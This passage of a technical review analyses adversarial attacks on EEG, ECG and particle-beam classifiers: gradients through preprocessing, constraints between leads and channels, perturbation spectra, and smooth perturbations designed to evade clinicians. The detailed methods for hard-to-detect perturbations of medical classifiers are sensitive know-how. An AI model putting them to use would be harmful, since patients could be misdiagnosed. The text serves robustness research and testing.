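compared with its usual size. This explains why slow electrode noise was so damaging in Mohammadi and Zarei's audit. With noise peaks of 200 µV, the median factor in twelve recordings was 0.27 for SeizureTransformer and 0.15 for EEGNet. SeizureTransformer normalizes first and filters later, so the filter removes most of the slow noise only after it has inflated the divisor. EEGNet filters first, but its filter starts at 0.5 Hz and the noise extends to about 1 Hz. A 5% perturbation added after normalization could never shrink the EEG to a quarter of its size.

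The divisor used for scaling also affects how large a perturbation a given epsilon allows. *FEMBA on the Edge* divides by the interquartile range, which is 1.35 standard deviations for normally distributed readings. An epsilon of 0.1 on the scaled input therefore allows a change of up to 13.5% of a standard deviation.

### Gradients through the preprocessing

An attacker who sets the bound on an earlier version of the signal needs the gradient with respect to that version. The chain rule gives it if every preprocessing step after that point is differentiable. Suppose a step multiplies the signal by a matrix, $y = Ax$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is then $A^\top g$. Filtering and changing the reference are both steps of this kind. For a filter, multiplying by $A^\top$ means running the gradient through the same filter backwards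 in time, so the filter removes the same frequencies from the gradient as from the signal.

Zhang and Wu tried this on a longer pipeline for their motor imagery data. A spatial filter called common spatial patterns first combines the 22 EEG channels into eight weighted sums. A short-time Fourier transform then measures the strength of each frequency in successive short stretches of these sums. A convolutional network classifies the resulting spectrogram.

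Take one stretch of a sum, with readings $y_t$ and weights $w_t$ that fade out its ends. If the spectrogram stores power, its entry for frequency $\omega$ is $S = a^2 + b^2$, where $a = \sum_t w_t y_t\cos\omega t$ and $b = \sum_t w_t y_t\sin\omega t$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial y_t} = 2w_t\,(a\cos\omega t + b\sin\omega t),$$

which is a wave of frequency $\omega$ in phase with the one already in the signal. To raise the power at 10 Hz, the attacker strengthens the existing 10 Hz wave, and to lower it, the attacker adds the opposite wave. Multiplying by the transposed spatial filter then distributes these changes over the 22 channels.

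Zhang and Wu applied the bound to the EEG, not the spectrogram. With an epsilon of 0.05, one gradient step lowered mean accuracy from 74.2% to 20.4%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 72.2%. Accuracy after the attack was highest, at 26.7%, for a person whose clean EEG the network classified with only 58.6% accuracy. The spatial filter ignores at least 14 of the 22 independent ways the channels can change at any moment, but the gradient already accounts for that.

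### Attacks that have to survive a filter

If an attacker injects a perturbation at the electrodes, the recorder filters it along with the heart's signal. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, therefore put a filter inside the attack. They convert the perturbation to the frequency domain, set the components below 0.05 Hz and at 50 or 60 Hz to zero, convert it back and add it to the ECG. The attack is therefore optimized without the frequencies that the recorder would remove. In simulations that also shifted the perturbation in time, 99.64% of the attacks succeeded.

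Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, penalized unwanted frequencies instead of removing them. They then built hardware in which a signal generator added the perturbation to an ECG sensor's readings. The success rate reached 65.4% during optimization, but only three to five of 40 hardware attempts worked. The system they attacked also cuts the ECG into heartbeats before classifying them. Large perturbations made it detect heartbeats that did not exist, so the researchers also had to limit the perturbation's amplitude.

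Filtering a finished perturbation is simpler than filtering the gradient at every step, but it may ruin the perturbation. Jia and Liao compared the two methods. On the network they attacked, the success rates were almost equal, at 80.3% for filtering at the end and 82.5% for filtering at every step. When they tried the same perturbations on a different residual network, the rates were 16.6% and 58.1%, but on a third network filtering at the end did slightly better. The two methods also use different optimizers, so the large gap may not be due to when the filter is applied.

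### Normalized windows that no recording can produce

A bound after normalization has another problem, which Fink and colleagues analysed at CERN using beam-loss signals rather than biosignals. When a crystal in the Large Hadron Collider is at the right angle, it steers stray particles into an absorber. As the crystal rotates, one monitor measures losses near the crystal and another measures them at the absorber. The network classifies each two-channel window as "no channeling", "partial well" or "channeling" (good alignment). Before classification, software z-normalizes each channel using only that window's mean and standard deviation, then pads the front of the window with zeros to reach 630 readings.

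Fink and colleagues sketch a short proof that some points within any epsilon of a normalized window cannot come from any signal:

1. Take a window in which neither channel is constant. After normalization, each channel has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1, leaving the padding aside.
2. Change one reading by less than epsilon, so that the mean is no longer 0. The new table is still inside the bound.
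3. If some signal $X'$ produced this table, the table would have a mean of 0, because normalization guarantees it. So no such signal exists.

A perturbation computed on normalized data may have no effect when applied to the raw signal. Suppose a normalized channel has the four readings 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the gradient there is 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 raises all four readings by 0.1, which to first order should raise the loss by 0.08. But adding the same constant to every reading in the raw signal leaves the loss unchanged, because normalization subtracts the constant.

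The correct gradient has to account for the effect of each reading on the mean and standard deviation. Write $g_t$ for the gradient with respect to the normalized reading $z_t$, and a bar for an average over the window. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(g_t - \bar g - z_t\,\overline{gz}\right).$$

If the raw standard deviation is 1, this gives 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 in the example. The attacker should therefore lower the second and third readings, even though the first gradient was positive for both. The predicted increase is only 0.02.

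The proof shows that impossible points exist, but it doesn't establish whether they matter for a particular attack. A jagged perturbation that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the signal leaves the mean at 0 and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. With an epsilon of 0.1, renormalizing shrinks the perturbed signal by only 0.5%. Renormalizing removes much more of a slow perturbation that shifts most of the window in one direction. Chen and colleagues had already avoided the problem by keeping the mean of the attacked ECG at 0 and its variance at 1.

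### An attack through the whole pipeline

To attack the raw signal with standard software, Fink and colleagues put a wrapper, an extra differentiable layer, in front of the network. The attack adjusts numbers $u$ between −1 and 1, and the wrapper turns them into a perturbed signal:

$$\hat x_{t,c} = x_{t,c} + \sigma_c\left(\varepsilon^{\text{com}}u^{\text{com}}_{t} + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}}u^{\text{ind}}_{t,c}\right).$$

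It then normalizes $\hat x$ with its new mean and standard deviation, sets the padding to zero and passes the result to the network. The perturbation has two parts. The two channels share $u^{\text{com}}$, which represents beam fluctuations that affect both monitors, while $u^{\text{ind}}$ is separate for each channel and represents electronic noise. In the main tests, the limits were 0.10 for $u^{\text{com}}$ and 0.02 for $u^{\text{ind}}$, based on the noise in ordinary recordings, so a reading could change by up to 12% of its channel's standard deviation.

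The shared part restricts the attacker most when the loss rises with one channel and falls with the other. If raising either channel by one standard deviation would raise the loss by 1, both parts help, and the gain at that moment is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. If raising one of the channels would instead lower the loss by 1, the shared part has no net effect, and the gain is only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

Fink and colleagues ran PGD on 296 test windows. Without an attack, the network classified 93.9% of them correctly. They used two attack libraries, Foolbox and ART, and also tried versions that left out parts of the pipeline. They then passed every supposed adversarial example through the real pipeline and counted it only if the prediction still changed and the perturbation met the padding constraint and stayed within each channel's limit. The table gives robust accuracy before and after this check.

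| What the attack ignored | Library | Reported by the attack | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Nothing | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Changes in the mean and standard deviation | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| The padding | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| The shared part | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| The shared part, normalization and padding | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

The last row shows the result of running the software directly on the normalized input with a single epsilon of 0.12. Only about 28 of the 296 windows appeared robust before the check, but about 227 did after it, so roughly three quarters of the reported successes were invalid.

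The rows for normalization and padding show that an incomplete attack can also miss adversarial examples, even while exaggerating their number. Both attacks reported more successes than the complete ART attack but found fewer real adversarial examples. The attack that could alter the padding had so little effect through the rest of the input that robust accuracy after the check was 0.919, close to the clean accuracy.

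Two rows end below 0.794, presumably because the check did not enforce the split into shared and separate parts and so accepted perturbations outside the intended set. The complete attack's results differed by 4.4 points between the two libraries with the same settings, so even the full-pipeline figures are estimates.

Fink and colleagues next fine-tuned the network on PGD examples computed during training. The next table lists the limit on the shared part before the limit on the separate part.

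| Network | No attack | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.20 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

The gain grew with the size of the perturbation, from 4.7 to 18.6 percentage points. Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked examples also improved accuracy on unattacked data by adding to scarce training data, but the increase was 0.4 points, or about one more window classified correctly. They also found that fine-tuning worked better than training on adversarial examples from the start, but they gave no figures for that comparison.

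How much of this applies to biosignals depends on the pipeline. The proof holds for any classifier that normalizes each window by its own statistics. It is weaker for EEGNet in Mohammadi and Zarei's audit, where normalization uses the statistics of the entire recording, because changing four seconds of the recording hardly affects them. The padding problem does not occur in PTB-XL, where every ECG lasts ten seconds, but it can occur in collections with recordings of different lengths. The wrapper works for any differentiable pipeline. EEG also has a natural shared part, because noise at a common reference electrode changes every channel by the same voltage. The limits and accuracies, however, apply only to CERN's monitors.

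### One perturbation for overlapping windows

At CERN, the window moves forward one reading at a time, so neighbouring windows share almost all their readings. Fink and colleagues define an adversarial sequence as a run of misclassified windows in which each shared reading keeps the same perturbation. After perturbing one window, the attacker can choose the perturbation of only the newest reading in the next. Proving that no such choice would continue the run is as hard as proving a network robust in general, so the researchers only searched for examples.

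They optimized a single perturbation over windows 190 to 205 of one recording together, to lower the probability of the correct class, "channeling". The prediction in those windows changed smoothly to "partial well", and the classification of the rest of the recording stayed the same. This demonstration used only one recording, so it gives no success rate.

The same rule would matter for seizure detection, because Mohammadi and Zarei perturb each of EEGNet's overlapping windows separately. A joint attack would probably be weaker, since each reading could have only one change, which would have to work in every window containing that reading.

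### ECG leads that depend on one another

A standard ECG has 12 leads, but only eight of them are independent. Electrodes on the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL) provide all six limb leads. Lead I is LA − RA, lead II is LL − RA, and lead III is LL − LA, so

$$\text{III} = \text{II} - \text{I}.$$

This is Einthoven's law. Goldberger's equations give the other three limb leads:

$$\text{aVR} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{I}+\text{II}), \qquad \text{aVL} = \text{I}-\tfrac{1}{2}\text{II}, \qquad \text{aVF} = \text{II}-\tfrac{1}{2}\text{I}.$$

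FGSM changes every lead by epsilon, regardless of these relations. The table shows how much the other limb leads would have to change, in units of epsilon, when leads I and II each change by epsilon.

| Lead I | Lead II | Lead III | aVR | aVL | aVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

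Lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so if leads I and II each change by ±ε, lead III must change by 0 or ±2ε. FGSM changes all three by ±ε, which makes its perturbation of the raw limb leads impossible at every time step unless some gradient entry is exactly zero. This is easy to detect because I − II + III is zero in a genuine recording, apart from rounding, which contributes at most 1.5 µV in PTB-XL. After FGSM with ε = 10 µV, the sum is close to ±10 or ±30 µV. Normalizing each lead separately makes the relation less obvious, but with fixed statistics the changes must still satisfy $\sigma_{\text{III}}\,\delta_{\text{III}} = \sigma_{\text{II}}\,\delta_{\text{II}} - \sigma_{\text{I}}\,\delta_{\text{I}}$.

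An attacker can respect the relations between leads by choosing changes only for leads I and II and the six chest leads, then calculating the rest. Suppose, ignoring the other leads, that the loss gradient per millivolt is 0.2 for lead I, 0.1 for lead II and 0.3 for lead III. With an epsilon of 0.01 mV, FGSM raises all three leads, and the predicted increase in loss is 0.006. Substituting III = II − I changes the gradient to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for lead I and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for lead II. The sign rule then lowers lead I and raises lead II, but lead III rises by 0.02 mV, twice the limit. If lead III must also stay within epsilon, the best choice is to leave lead I unchanged and raise leads II and III by 0.01 mV. The predicted increase is then 0.004, a third less than FGSM's. The relations therefore change which perturbation is best as well as how much it raises the loss.

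Jia and Liao limit the amplitude, frequency and smoothness of their 12-lead perturbations, but these constraints don't keep lead III equal to II − I. Ordinary noise tests can also break the relations between leads. *TRACE* (2026) tests an ECG classifier by adding the same slow wave to all 12 normalized leads. Breathing could not produce this drift, because aVR has to fall if leads I and II both rise. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments* (2026) trains a network to reconstruct ECG signals and penalizes it when the reconstructed limb leads violate Einthoven's law or Goldberger's equations. An attacker could use the same penalty, but calculating the dependent leads from I and II would enforce the relations exactly.

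### EEG montages

EEG channels can depend on one another in the same way. The double banana, a common clinical montage, uses 19 electrodes and has 18 channels, each the voltage difference between two neighbouring electrodes. Mohammadi and Zarei prove that these channels have rank 16, meaning that only 16 can vary independently. The channels link the electrodes into three separate groups: eight on the left, eight on the right and three along the midline. Adding the same voltage to every electrode in one group changes no channel, so the rank is 19 − 3 = 16.

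The two missing dimensions correspond to two loops. On the left, one chain runs from the forehead electrode Fp1 through F3, C3 and P3 to O1 at the back of the head, and another runs from Fp1 through F7, T3 and T5 to O1. The four channels in each chain sum to the voltage Fp1 − O1, so the changes along the two chains must also have equal sums. The right side has the same constraint.

If FGSM moved all 18 channels by the same voltage with random signs, the left sums would agree at 27% of moments and the constraints on both sides would hold at about 7%, so a whole window of 512 moments would practically never be consistent. But the constraints remove only two of 18 dimensions, compared with four of 12 in the ECG, so enforcing them would probably weaken the attack less. With a common-average reference, the 19 changes must sum to zero at every moment, which is impossible if each is plus or minus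 the same epsilon, because 19 is odd.

Interpolation can create many more dependent channels. In one pipeline that *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacks, software calculates 45 channels from 22 recorded ones and then normalizes them. At least 23 of the 45 carry no independent information, so bounding each of the 45 separately would give an attacker more than twice as many free values as the recording has.

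Neither Zhang and Wu nor Mohammadi and Zarei enforce relations between channels in their EEG attacks, and Fink and colleagues' shared part only limits how far the two monitors can diverge. For the double banana, a tester could enforce these relations exactly by perturbing the electrode voltages. If $A$ is the matrix that turns 19 electrode voltages into 18 channels, the tester adds $A\delta$ to the channels, computes the gradient for $\delta$ as $A^\top g$ and clips $\delta$ at each electrode. The original electrode voltages can't be recovered from recordings stored only as bipolar channels, but the method still works because it needs only the changes in those voltages.

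## What the perturbations look like in time and frequency

An FGSM perturbation takes two values, plus and minus epsilon, and switches between them wherever the input gradient changes sign. Suppose six successive readings of an ECG lead have gradient entries of 0.20, 0.12, 0.03, −0.02, −0.15 and 0.01 per millivolt. With an epsilon of 10 µV, FGSM raises the first three readings by 10 µV, lowers the next two by 10 µV and raises the last by 10 µV. The perturbation stays at +10 µV while the gradient falls from 0.20 to 0.03, then drops by 20 µV between the third and fourth readings.

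PGD also produces intermediate levels, so many steps between neighbouring readings are smaller than twice epsilon, though they can still be conspicuous. Jia and Liao describe "square-wave" artefacts in PGD perturbations of ECGs, which look like random jitter when enlarged.

### What sets the switching rate

The rate at which the wave switches depends largely on the network's filters. Take a single channel and a first layer with filters $w_j$, and let $h_{j,t}$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of filter $j$ at time $t$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

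$$g_t = \sum_j \sum_k w_{j,k}\,h_{j,t-k}.$$

In a convolutional network, the gradient with respect to the input is a sum of copies of the first-layer filters, placed along the window and scaled by how strongly each filter output affects the loss. Long, smooth filters give a smooth gradient that rarely changes sign, while short or jagged filters can make it change sign every few readings. If the network first combines all its channels into one weighted sum, the perturbation changes sign at the same times in every channel, but channels with negative weights have the opposite sign to those with positive weights.

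Taking the sign also adds frequencies that the gradient does not contain. If the gradient is a 4 Hz sine wave, the perturbation is a 4 Hz square wave. About 81% of its power is at 4 Hz, 9% is at 12 Hz, and the rest is at 20 Hz and higher odd multiples. An FGSM perturbation therefore contains some higher frequencies even when the network responds only to slow waves.

### The same wave on an ECG and an EEG

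A step is easy to see if it is much larger than the usual difference between neighbouring readings. Setting epsilon to 5% of the standard deviation gives an SNR of 26 dB for both an ECG lead with a standard deviation of 200 µV and an EEG channel with one of 20 µV.

On the ECG, the wave steps by 20 µV. Most of the lead's standard deviation comes from the brief QRS complexes, and the recording noise between heartbeats may be only about 2 µV. Neighbouring readings there typically differ by 2 × √2, or about 3 µV, so the steps are about seven times the typical difference. On the EEG, the wave steps by 2 µV. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, they typically differ by 20 × √0.2, or about 9 µV. The steps are less than a quarter of that, so the signal's own irregularities hide them.

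Mohammadi and Zarei had to magnify their 5% perturbation of background EEG tenfold to make it visible in a plot. A perturbation of the same size lowered the predicted seizure probability from 0.90 to 0.12 for a window containing a real seizure.

Larger limits can make perturbations visible in any signal. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* sets epsilon to 10% of the range between a window's lowest and highest readings. For an ECG lead that spans 1.2 mV and has a standard deviation of 0.15 mV, this allows changes of up to 0.12 mV in either direction and an SNR as low as about 2 dB. A jump from the lower limit to the upper limit would be 2.4 mm high on standard ECG paper.

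### Zhang and Wu's frequency analysis

Zhang and Wu examined the frequencies in their P300 perturbations. They split the windows that each network misclassified after the attack into those with a target flash and those without. They then used wavelets, which measure the strength of each frequency at each moment, to compute average spectrograms of the original EEG and the perturbations in one randomly chosen channel.

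The EEG spectrograms looked alike for all three networks. The difference between target and non-target windows peaked at around 0.2 seconds, which may mark the onset of the P300. The perturbations differed much more:

| Network | Where the perturbation's energy was |
|---|---|
| EEGNet | mostly at 3–5 Hz, in the first 0.8 seconds |
| DeepCNN | somewhat more scattered |
| ShallowCNN | spread almost evenly over time and frequency |

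Their total power was nearly the same, so the contrast comes from their shape. For EEGNet, the contrast is also too strong to be chance, because random changes of plus or minus epsilon at 256 readings per second spread their power evenly from 0 to 128 Hz, with only 1.6% of it between 3 and 5 Hz.

The P300 is a slow wave, and half a cycle at 4 Hz lasts an eighth of a second, so EEGNet's perturbation is consistent with a network that detects the P300 by its slow shape. ShallowCNN may depend on a wider range of frequencies because its design follows a method that filters EEG into several frequency bands and compares their power. Zhang and Wu suggest that the spectra reflect the characteristics of each classifier, and that this helps explain why perturbations transferred better between EEGNet and DeepCNN than between either of them and ShallowCNN.

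These spectrograms give limited evidence about a network's features. FGSM discards the size of the gradient, so ShallowCNN's even spectrum could come partly from stretches where the gradient is close to zero and its sign is almost arbitrary. The 0.8-second limit for EEGNet is also puzzling. Its perturbation had the same SNR as the random noise, which changes every sample by epsilon, so the perturbation must continue at full strength through the last 0.2 seconds. Either its energy moves to other frequencies there, or the wavelet analysis loses some of it at the edge of the window. A spectrogram of the raw gradient would be better evidence of what the network responds to.

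A perturbation's effect depends on the timing of each frequency as well as its strength. ShallowCNN's perturbation has a nearly flat spectrum, like random noise, but it did far more damage than the noise because its changes are timed to raise the loss.

### Other perturbation spectra

*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) repeated this kind of analysis for a small, fully connected network that estimates a number from EEG instead of choosing a class. Most of the perturbations' energy was between 3 and 10 Hz and was spread almost evenly over time. Two different attacks produced similar patterns, which suggests that the spectrum depended more on the network and its task than on the attack. The average spectrograms of the original and attacked EEG did not differ noticeably.

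The link between frequency and feature is clearest in a speller whose characters each flicker at a different rate. The EEG at the back of the head follows the flicker the user is looking at, and the speller uses it to identify the character. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), a perturbation made the speller choose a character flickering at 13 Hz when the user was watching one at 8 Hz. The averaged EEG still followed the 8 Hz flicker after the attack, but the perturbation had added a weak 13 Hz wave.

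Perturbations generated without a frequency limit often contain a lot of fast activity. Jia and Liao's power spectrum of a 10 µV PGD attack on ECGs shows strong high-frequency content. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) found abrupt jitter in FGSM and PGD perturbations of radio signals, with energy across the whole frequency band.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, describe FGSM perturbations as mostly slow square waves, but their measurements do not fit that description well. For one network on an ECG dataset, the FGSM perturbations had an L2 norm of 15.82, and their low-frequency part had a norm of 4.86. If the two norms are on the same scale, low frequencies had only about 9% of the power. The share was the same for PGD on that network, but on another network it was 8% for FGSM and 15% for PGD. They also argue that an attack that follows the gradient itself produces less low-frequency content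 than one that follows the gradient's signs, but the opposite was true in six of their nine comparisons.

### Which frequencies change the answer

A perturbation can contain many frequencies that contribute little to the misclassification. Confining the attack to a chosen band can identify the important ones. On the MIT-BIH arrhythmia recordings and the CHB-MIT seizure recordings, changes between 0 and 5 Hz lower classification performance most steeply. Excluding the attack from the 5–20 Hz band, which contains much of the QRS complex, makes ECG networks considerably more robust. EEG networks remain highly sensitive to slow changes even under strict frequency limits.

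Removing a frequency band, rather than perturbing it, tests whether the network needs the information there. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) tested two large pretrained EEG networks and two conventional ones on epilepsy recordings, removing 18 bands one at a time, each about 4 Hz wide, from 0.1 to 72 Hz. The significant losses in performance came mainly from removing the lowest band, 0.1–4 Hz, where slow waves are prominent in such recordings. This agrees with the results of the band-limited attacks, although a network can be sensitive to perturbations at a frequency that it hardly needs for unaltered recordings.

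Slow activity in a biosignal can be part of the spectrum's broad background rather than a particular brain wave. The power of this background falls steadily as frequency rises, and it varies with arousal, age and disease. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) found that accurate networks can rely on this background instead of the rhythms or waveforms that researchers use to explain the networks' decisions. How much they rely on it depends on the task. An effective perturbation for such a network might alter the balance of power across many frequencies and have no clear peak.

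### Two perturbations with the same epsilon

A perturbation can count as visible by one measure but not by another. For example, suppose ten seconds of one ECG lead, recorded at 500 readings per second, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200 µV. One perturbation is a smooth 1 Hz sine wave that rises and falls by 10 µV, and another alternates between +10 and −10 µV from each reading to the next. Neither is correlated with the ECG in this example.

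| Measure | Smooth wave | Alternating wave |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 10 µV | 10 µV |
| L2 norm | 500 µV | 707 µV |
| SNR | 29 dB | 26 dB |
| Correlation between original and altered lead | 0.9994 | 0.9988 |
| Structural similarity over the whole lead | 0.9994 | 0.9988 |
| Roughness | 0.008 µV² | 400 µV² |

Only roughness separates them clearly, by a factor of about 50,000. Chen and colleagues define it as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

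$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}).$$

Roughness depends on the order of the perturbation's values, but the L2 norm, SNR and correlation would not change if those values were shuffled in time, as long as the perturbation stayed uncorrelated with the signal.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) made a similar comparison on a photograph of peppers. Its detector measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. A smooth wave with an epsilon of 16 brightness levels out of 255 changed the clean image's score by no more than 1%. FGSM with the same epsilon raised the score most, and PGD raised it less because it did not move every pixel to its limit.

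Roughness can be low even for large changes if they are slow. If the smooth wave in the example were 1 mV high instead of 10 µV, its roughness would be 79 µV², still only a fifth of the alternating wave's, even though it would move the baseline up and down by as much as the height of a QRS complex. Roughness also depends on the sampling rate, since a slow wave changes less between readings that are closer together. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a measure that adds a small multiple of the squared L2 norm.

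Structural similarity compares the averages, spread and shared variation of two signals, usually in short stretches. Over the whole lead, the tall QRS complexes dominate the result. Between heartbeats, where the noise is 2 µV, the alternating wave raises the local variance from 4 to 104 µV². The standard formula adds constants to keep the result stable when both signals are nearly flat. Without them, the part of the formula that compares variation would give 2 × 4 / (4 + 104), or 0.07, for this stretch. With the usual constant for a lead that spans 1.2 mV, it gives 0.93.

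A perturbed signal can have a high structural similarity score and still look different from the original. Jia and Liao report a score above 0.93 for ECGs with changes of up to 0.2 mV in the chest leads, but the changes are visible in their plots.

### Whether slow or fast changes are easier to see

Gu and colleagues argue that fast oscillations are harder to notice than slow shifts in level. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view and try to make perturbations smooth. To test this, they showed 57 people without medical training an original ECG and two attacked versions. In 81.34% of the comparisons, most viewers judged the version made with the roughness measure to be closer to the original than the one made with the L2 norm. The L2 versions had rows of small peaks that rarely occur in a heartbeat. Viewers also preferred the roughness measure alone to the combined one, by a smaller margin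 (59.67% to 40.33%).

Gu and colleagues support their view with numerical measures, including the low-frequency content that their attack is designed to reduce. For ECGs, the viewers' judgements are stronger evidence, but they could depend on the scale of the display. At the standard paper speed of 25 mm per second, each millimetre holds 20 readings. The alternating wave in the example would merge into a line 0.2 mm thicker, and the smooth wave would move the line up or down by 0.1 mm. On an enlarged trace, the alternating wave would be an obvious zigzag.

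## Making perturbations smooth, sparse or physiologically plausible

An attacker can avoid a conspicuous zigzag by constraining the shape of the perturbation. The attacker can compute the perturbation from a set of parameters, using a formula that gives an acceptable shape for any parameter values, or can let every sample vary freely but penalize shapes that look wrong. Either way, the attacker gives up some perturbations that would have fooled the network, and neither method guarantees that a cardiologist would take the result for a genuine recording.

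### A hidden signal behind a smooth perturbation

Han and colleagues compute the perturbation as a running average of a hidden signal $u$, which is as long as the ECG. The weights come from Gaussian kernels, short bell-shaped lists of numbers that add up to one:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_j e^{-j^2/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

They use five kernels. The narrowest covers 5 readings with $\sigma = 1$ and the widest covers 19 with $\sigma = 10$. At 300 readings per second, these lengths correspond to about 17 and 63 milliseconds. The attack runs as follows, with the values in microvolts:

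1. Run ordinary PGD on the ECG for 20 steps of 1 µV with an epsilon of 10 µV, and use the resulting perturbation as the first hidden signal.
2. Smooth the hidden signal by convolving it with each of the five kernels.
3. Average the five results and add them to the original ECG.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden signal, and move each hidden value by 1 µV in the direction that raises the loss.
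5. Clip the hidden signal to between −10 and +10 µV, and return to line 2 until 40 steps are done.

The smoothed perturbation stays inside the per-sample bound because averaging the five kernels gives a single kernel with weights $v_k$, which are positive and add up to one. Therefore

$$|\delta_t| = \Big|\sum_k v_k\,u_{t-k}\Big| \le \sum_k v_k\,|u_{t-k}| \le \varepsilon\sum_k v_k = \varepsilon.$$

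The same weights limit how fast the perturbation can change. The largest weight, in the middle, is 0.165, and the others fall steadily on both sides. Neighbouring values of the perturbation can therefore differ by at most $2 \times 0.165 \times \varepsilon$, or 3.3 µV, compared with 20 µV without smoothing. In the earlier ECG example with 2 µV of recording noise, neighbouring readings between heartbeats already differed by about 3 µV, so even the largest possible step would hardly stand out.

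### Why the smoothing belongs inside the attack

Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation, like filtering one, can erase the attack. Take a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 µV, and smooth it with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At a reading of +10, the result is

$$\tfrac14(-10) + \tfrac12(10) + \tfrac14(-10) = 0,$$

and the same happens at every other reading. The five kernels of Han and colleagues would leave about 0.4 µV of this wave.

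If the smoothing is part of the attack, the gradient for the hidden signal is the input gradient smoothed with the same kernel. Suppose the input gradient alternates between 0.4 and −0.2 per millivolt. An FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 0.01 mV would alternate too, and raise the loss by 0.003 per reading on average. Smoothing that perturbation afterwards with the three weights would reduce the gain to zero. But the smoothed gradient is 0.1 per millivolt everywhere, so the attack on the hidden signal raises every value by 0.01 mV. Smoothing leaves this constant perturbation unchanged, and the loss still rises by 0.001 per reading, a third of the linear effect of unsmoothed FGSM.

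How much this matters depends on the network. The kernels barely change a perturbation that stays positive or negative for long stretches. When Jia and Liao filtered only at the end, their attack lost little effectiveness on the network it targeted, so the alternating wave is an extreme case.

### What the clinicians could tell

Han and colleagues trained a network on 90% of 8,528 ECG recordings and attacked it on the rest, 88% of which it classified correctly. They tried to make the network label atrial fibrillation as "normal", the mistake most likely to leave a patient untreated, and accepted any wrong answer for the other classes. The attack changed the predicted class of 74% of the ECGs that the network had classified correctly. They give no matching figure for ordinary PGD, so how much smoothing lowers the attack's success rate is unknown.

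A general medical specialist and a cardiac electrophysiologist (a heart rhythm specialist) judged the results. They nearly always put an attacked ECG in the same class as its original, but they saw both tracings together. That is easier than diagnosing each one separately, because people are more likely to answer "same" when two curves look nearly identical.

The attack does less well on the other test, in which clinicians tried to tell the attacked tracing from the original. With the smooth versions they were right 62% of the time on average, 59% for the general specialist and 65% for the electrophysiologist. If each judged all 100 pairs, someone guessing would get 59 or more right about 4% of the time, and 65 or more about 0.2% of the time. The electrophysiologist could evidently see something, so Han and colleagues' word "indistinguishable" is a little too strong.

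### Whether smooth adversarial examples are rare

Han and colleagues tested whether their adversarial examples were isolated curves that would stop working if any reading changed. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 µV to an adversarial perturbation, smoothed the sum with the same five kernels and clipped it to 10 µV. They did this 1,000 times for one ECG, and the network misclassified every result. Across the test recordings for which they had an adversarial example, the network misclassified 87.6% of the noisy versions.

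They then spliced pairs of the 1,000 curves at points where the two crossed, joining the left part of one to the right part of the other. The network misclassified these hybrids as well. Finally, they made 1,000 more curves by drawing a random value at each moment between the highest and lowest of the original curves, then smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of these too.

These experiments show that the perturbation does not have to be exact, which would help an attacker whose equipment adds noise. They are weaker evidence about how common adversarial examples are, because every new curve stays close to one that PGD had already found. Smoothing cancels much of the added noise and leaves a standard deviation of only about 1.5 µV. A thousand draws of this smoothed noise form a band reaching about 5 µV to either side of the centre. Curves made by smoothing random values from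 that band are even closer to the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 µV.

Random sampling also cannot support their stronger claim that all smooth signals in the band are adversarial. They describe the band as lying around the original ECG. If the band includes the original, it contains at least one smooth signal that the network classifies correctly. Estimating how rare adversarial examples are would require sampling smooth perturbations around the original without running PGD first.

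The journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, recommends care when evaluating these models on ECGs that someone may have altered, particularly where there are incentives to cause misclassification.

### Penalizing roughness

Chen and colleagues also looked for smooth perturbations of single-lead ECGs, but without a fixed epsilon. For a chosen wrong class $y^*$, they minimize

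$$d(\delta) + c\,\max\Big(\max_{k\ne y^*} z_k - z_{y^*},\ 0\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term becomes zero once the wrong class has the highest score, and from then on the search only reduces $d$. For $d$ they tried the squared L2 norm, the roughness measure from the previous section and a combination of the two.

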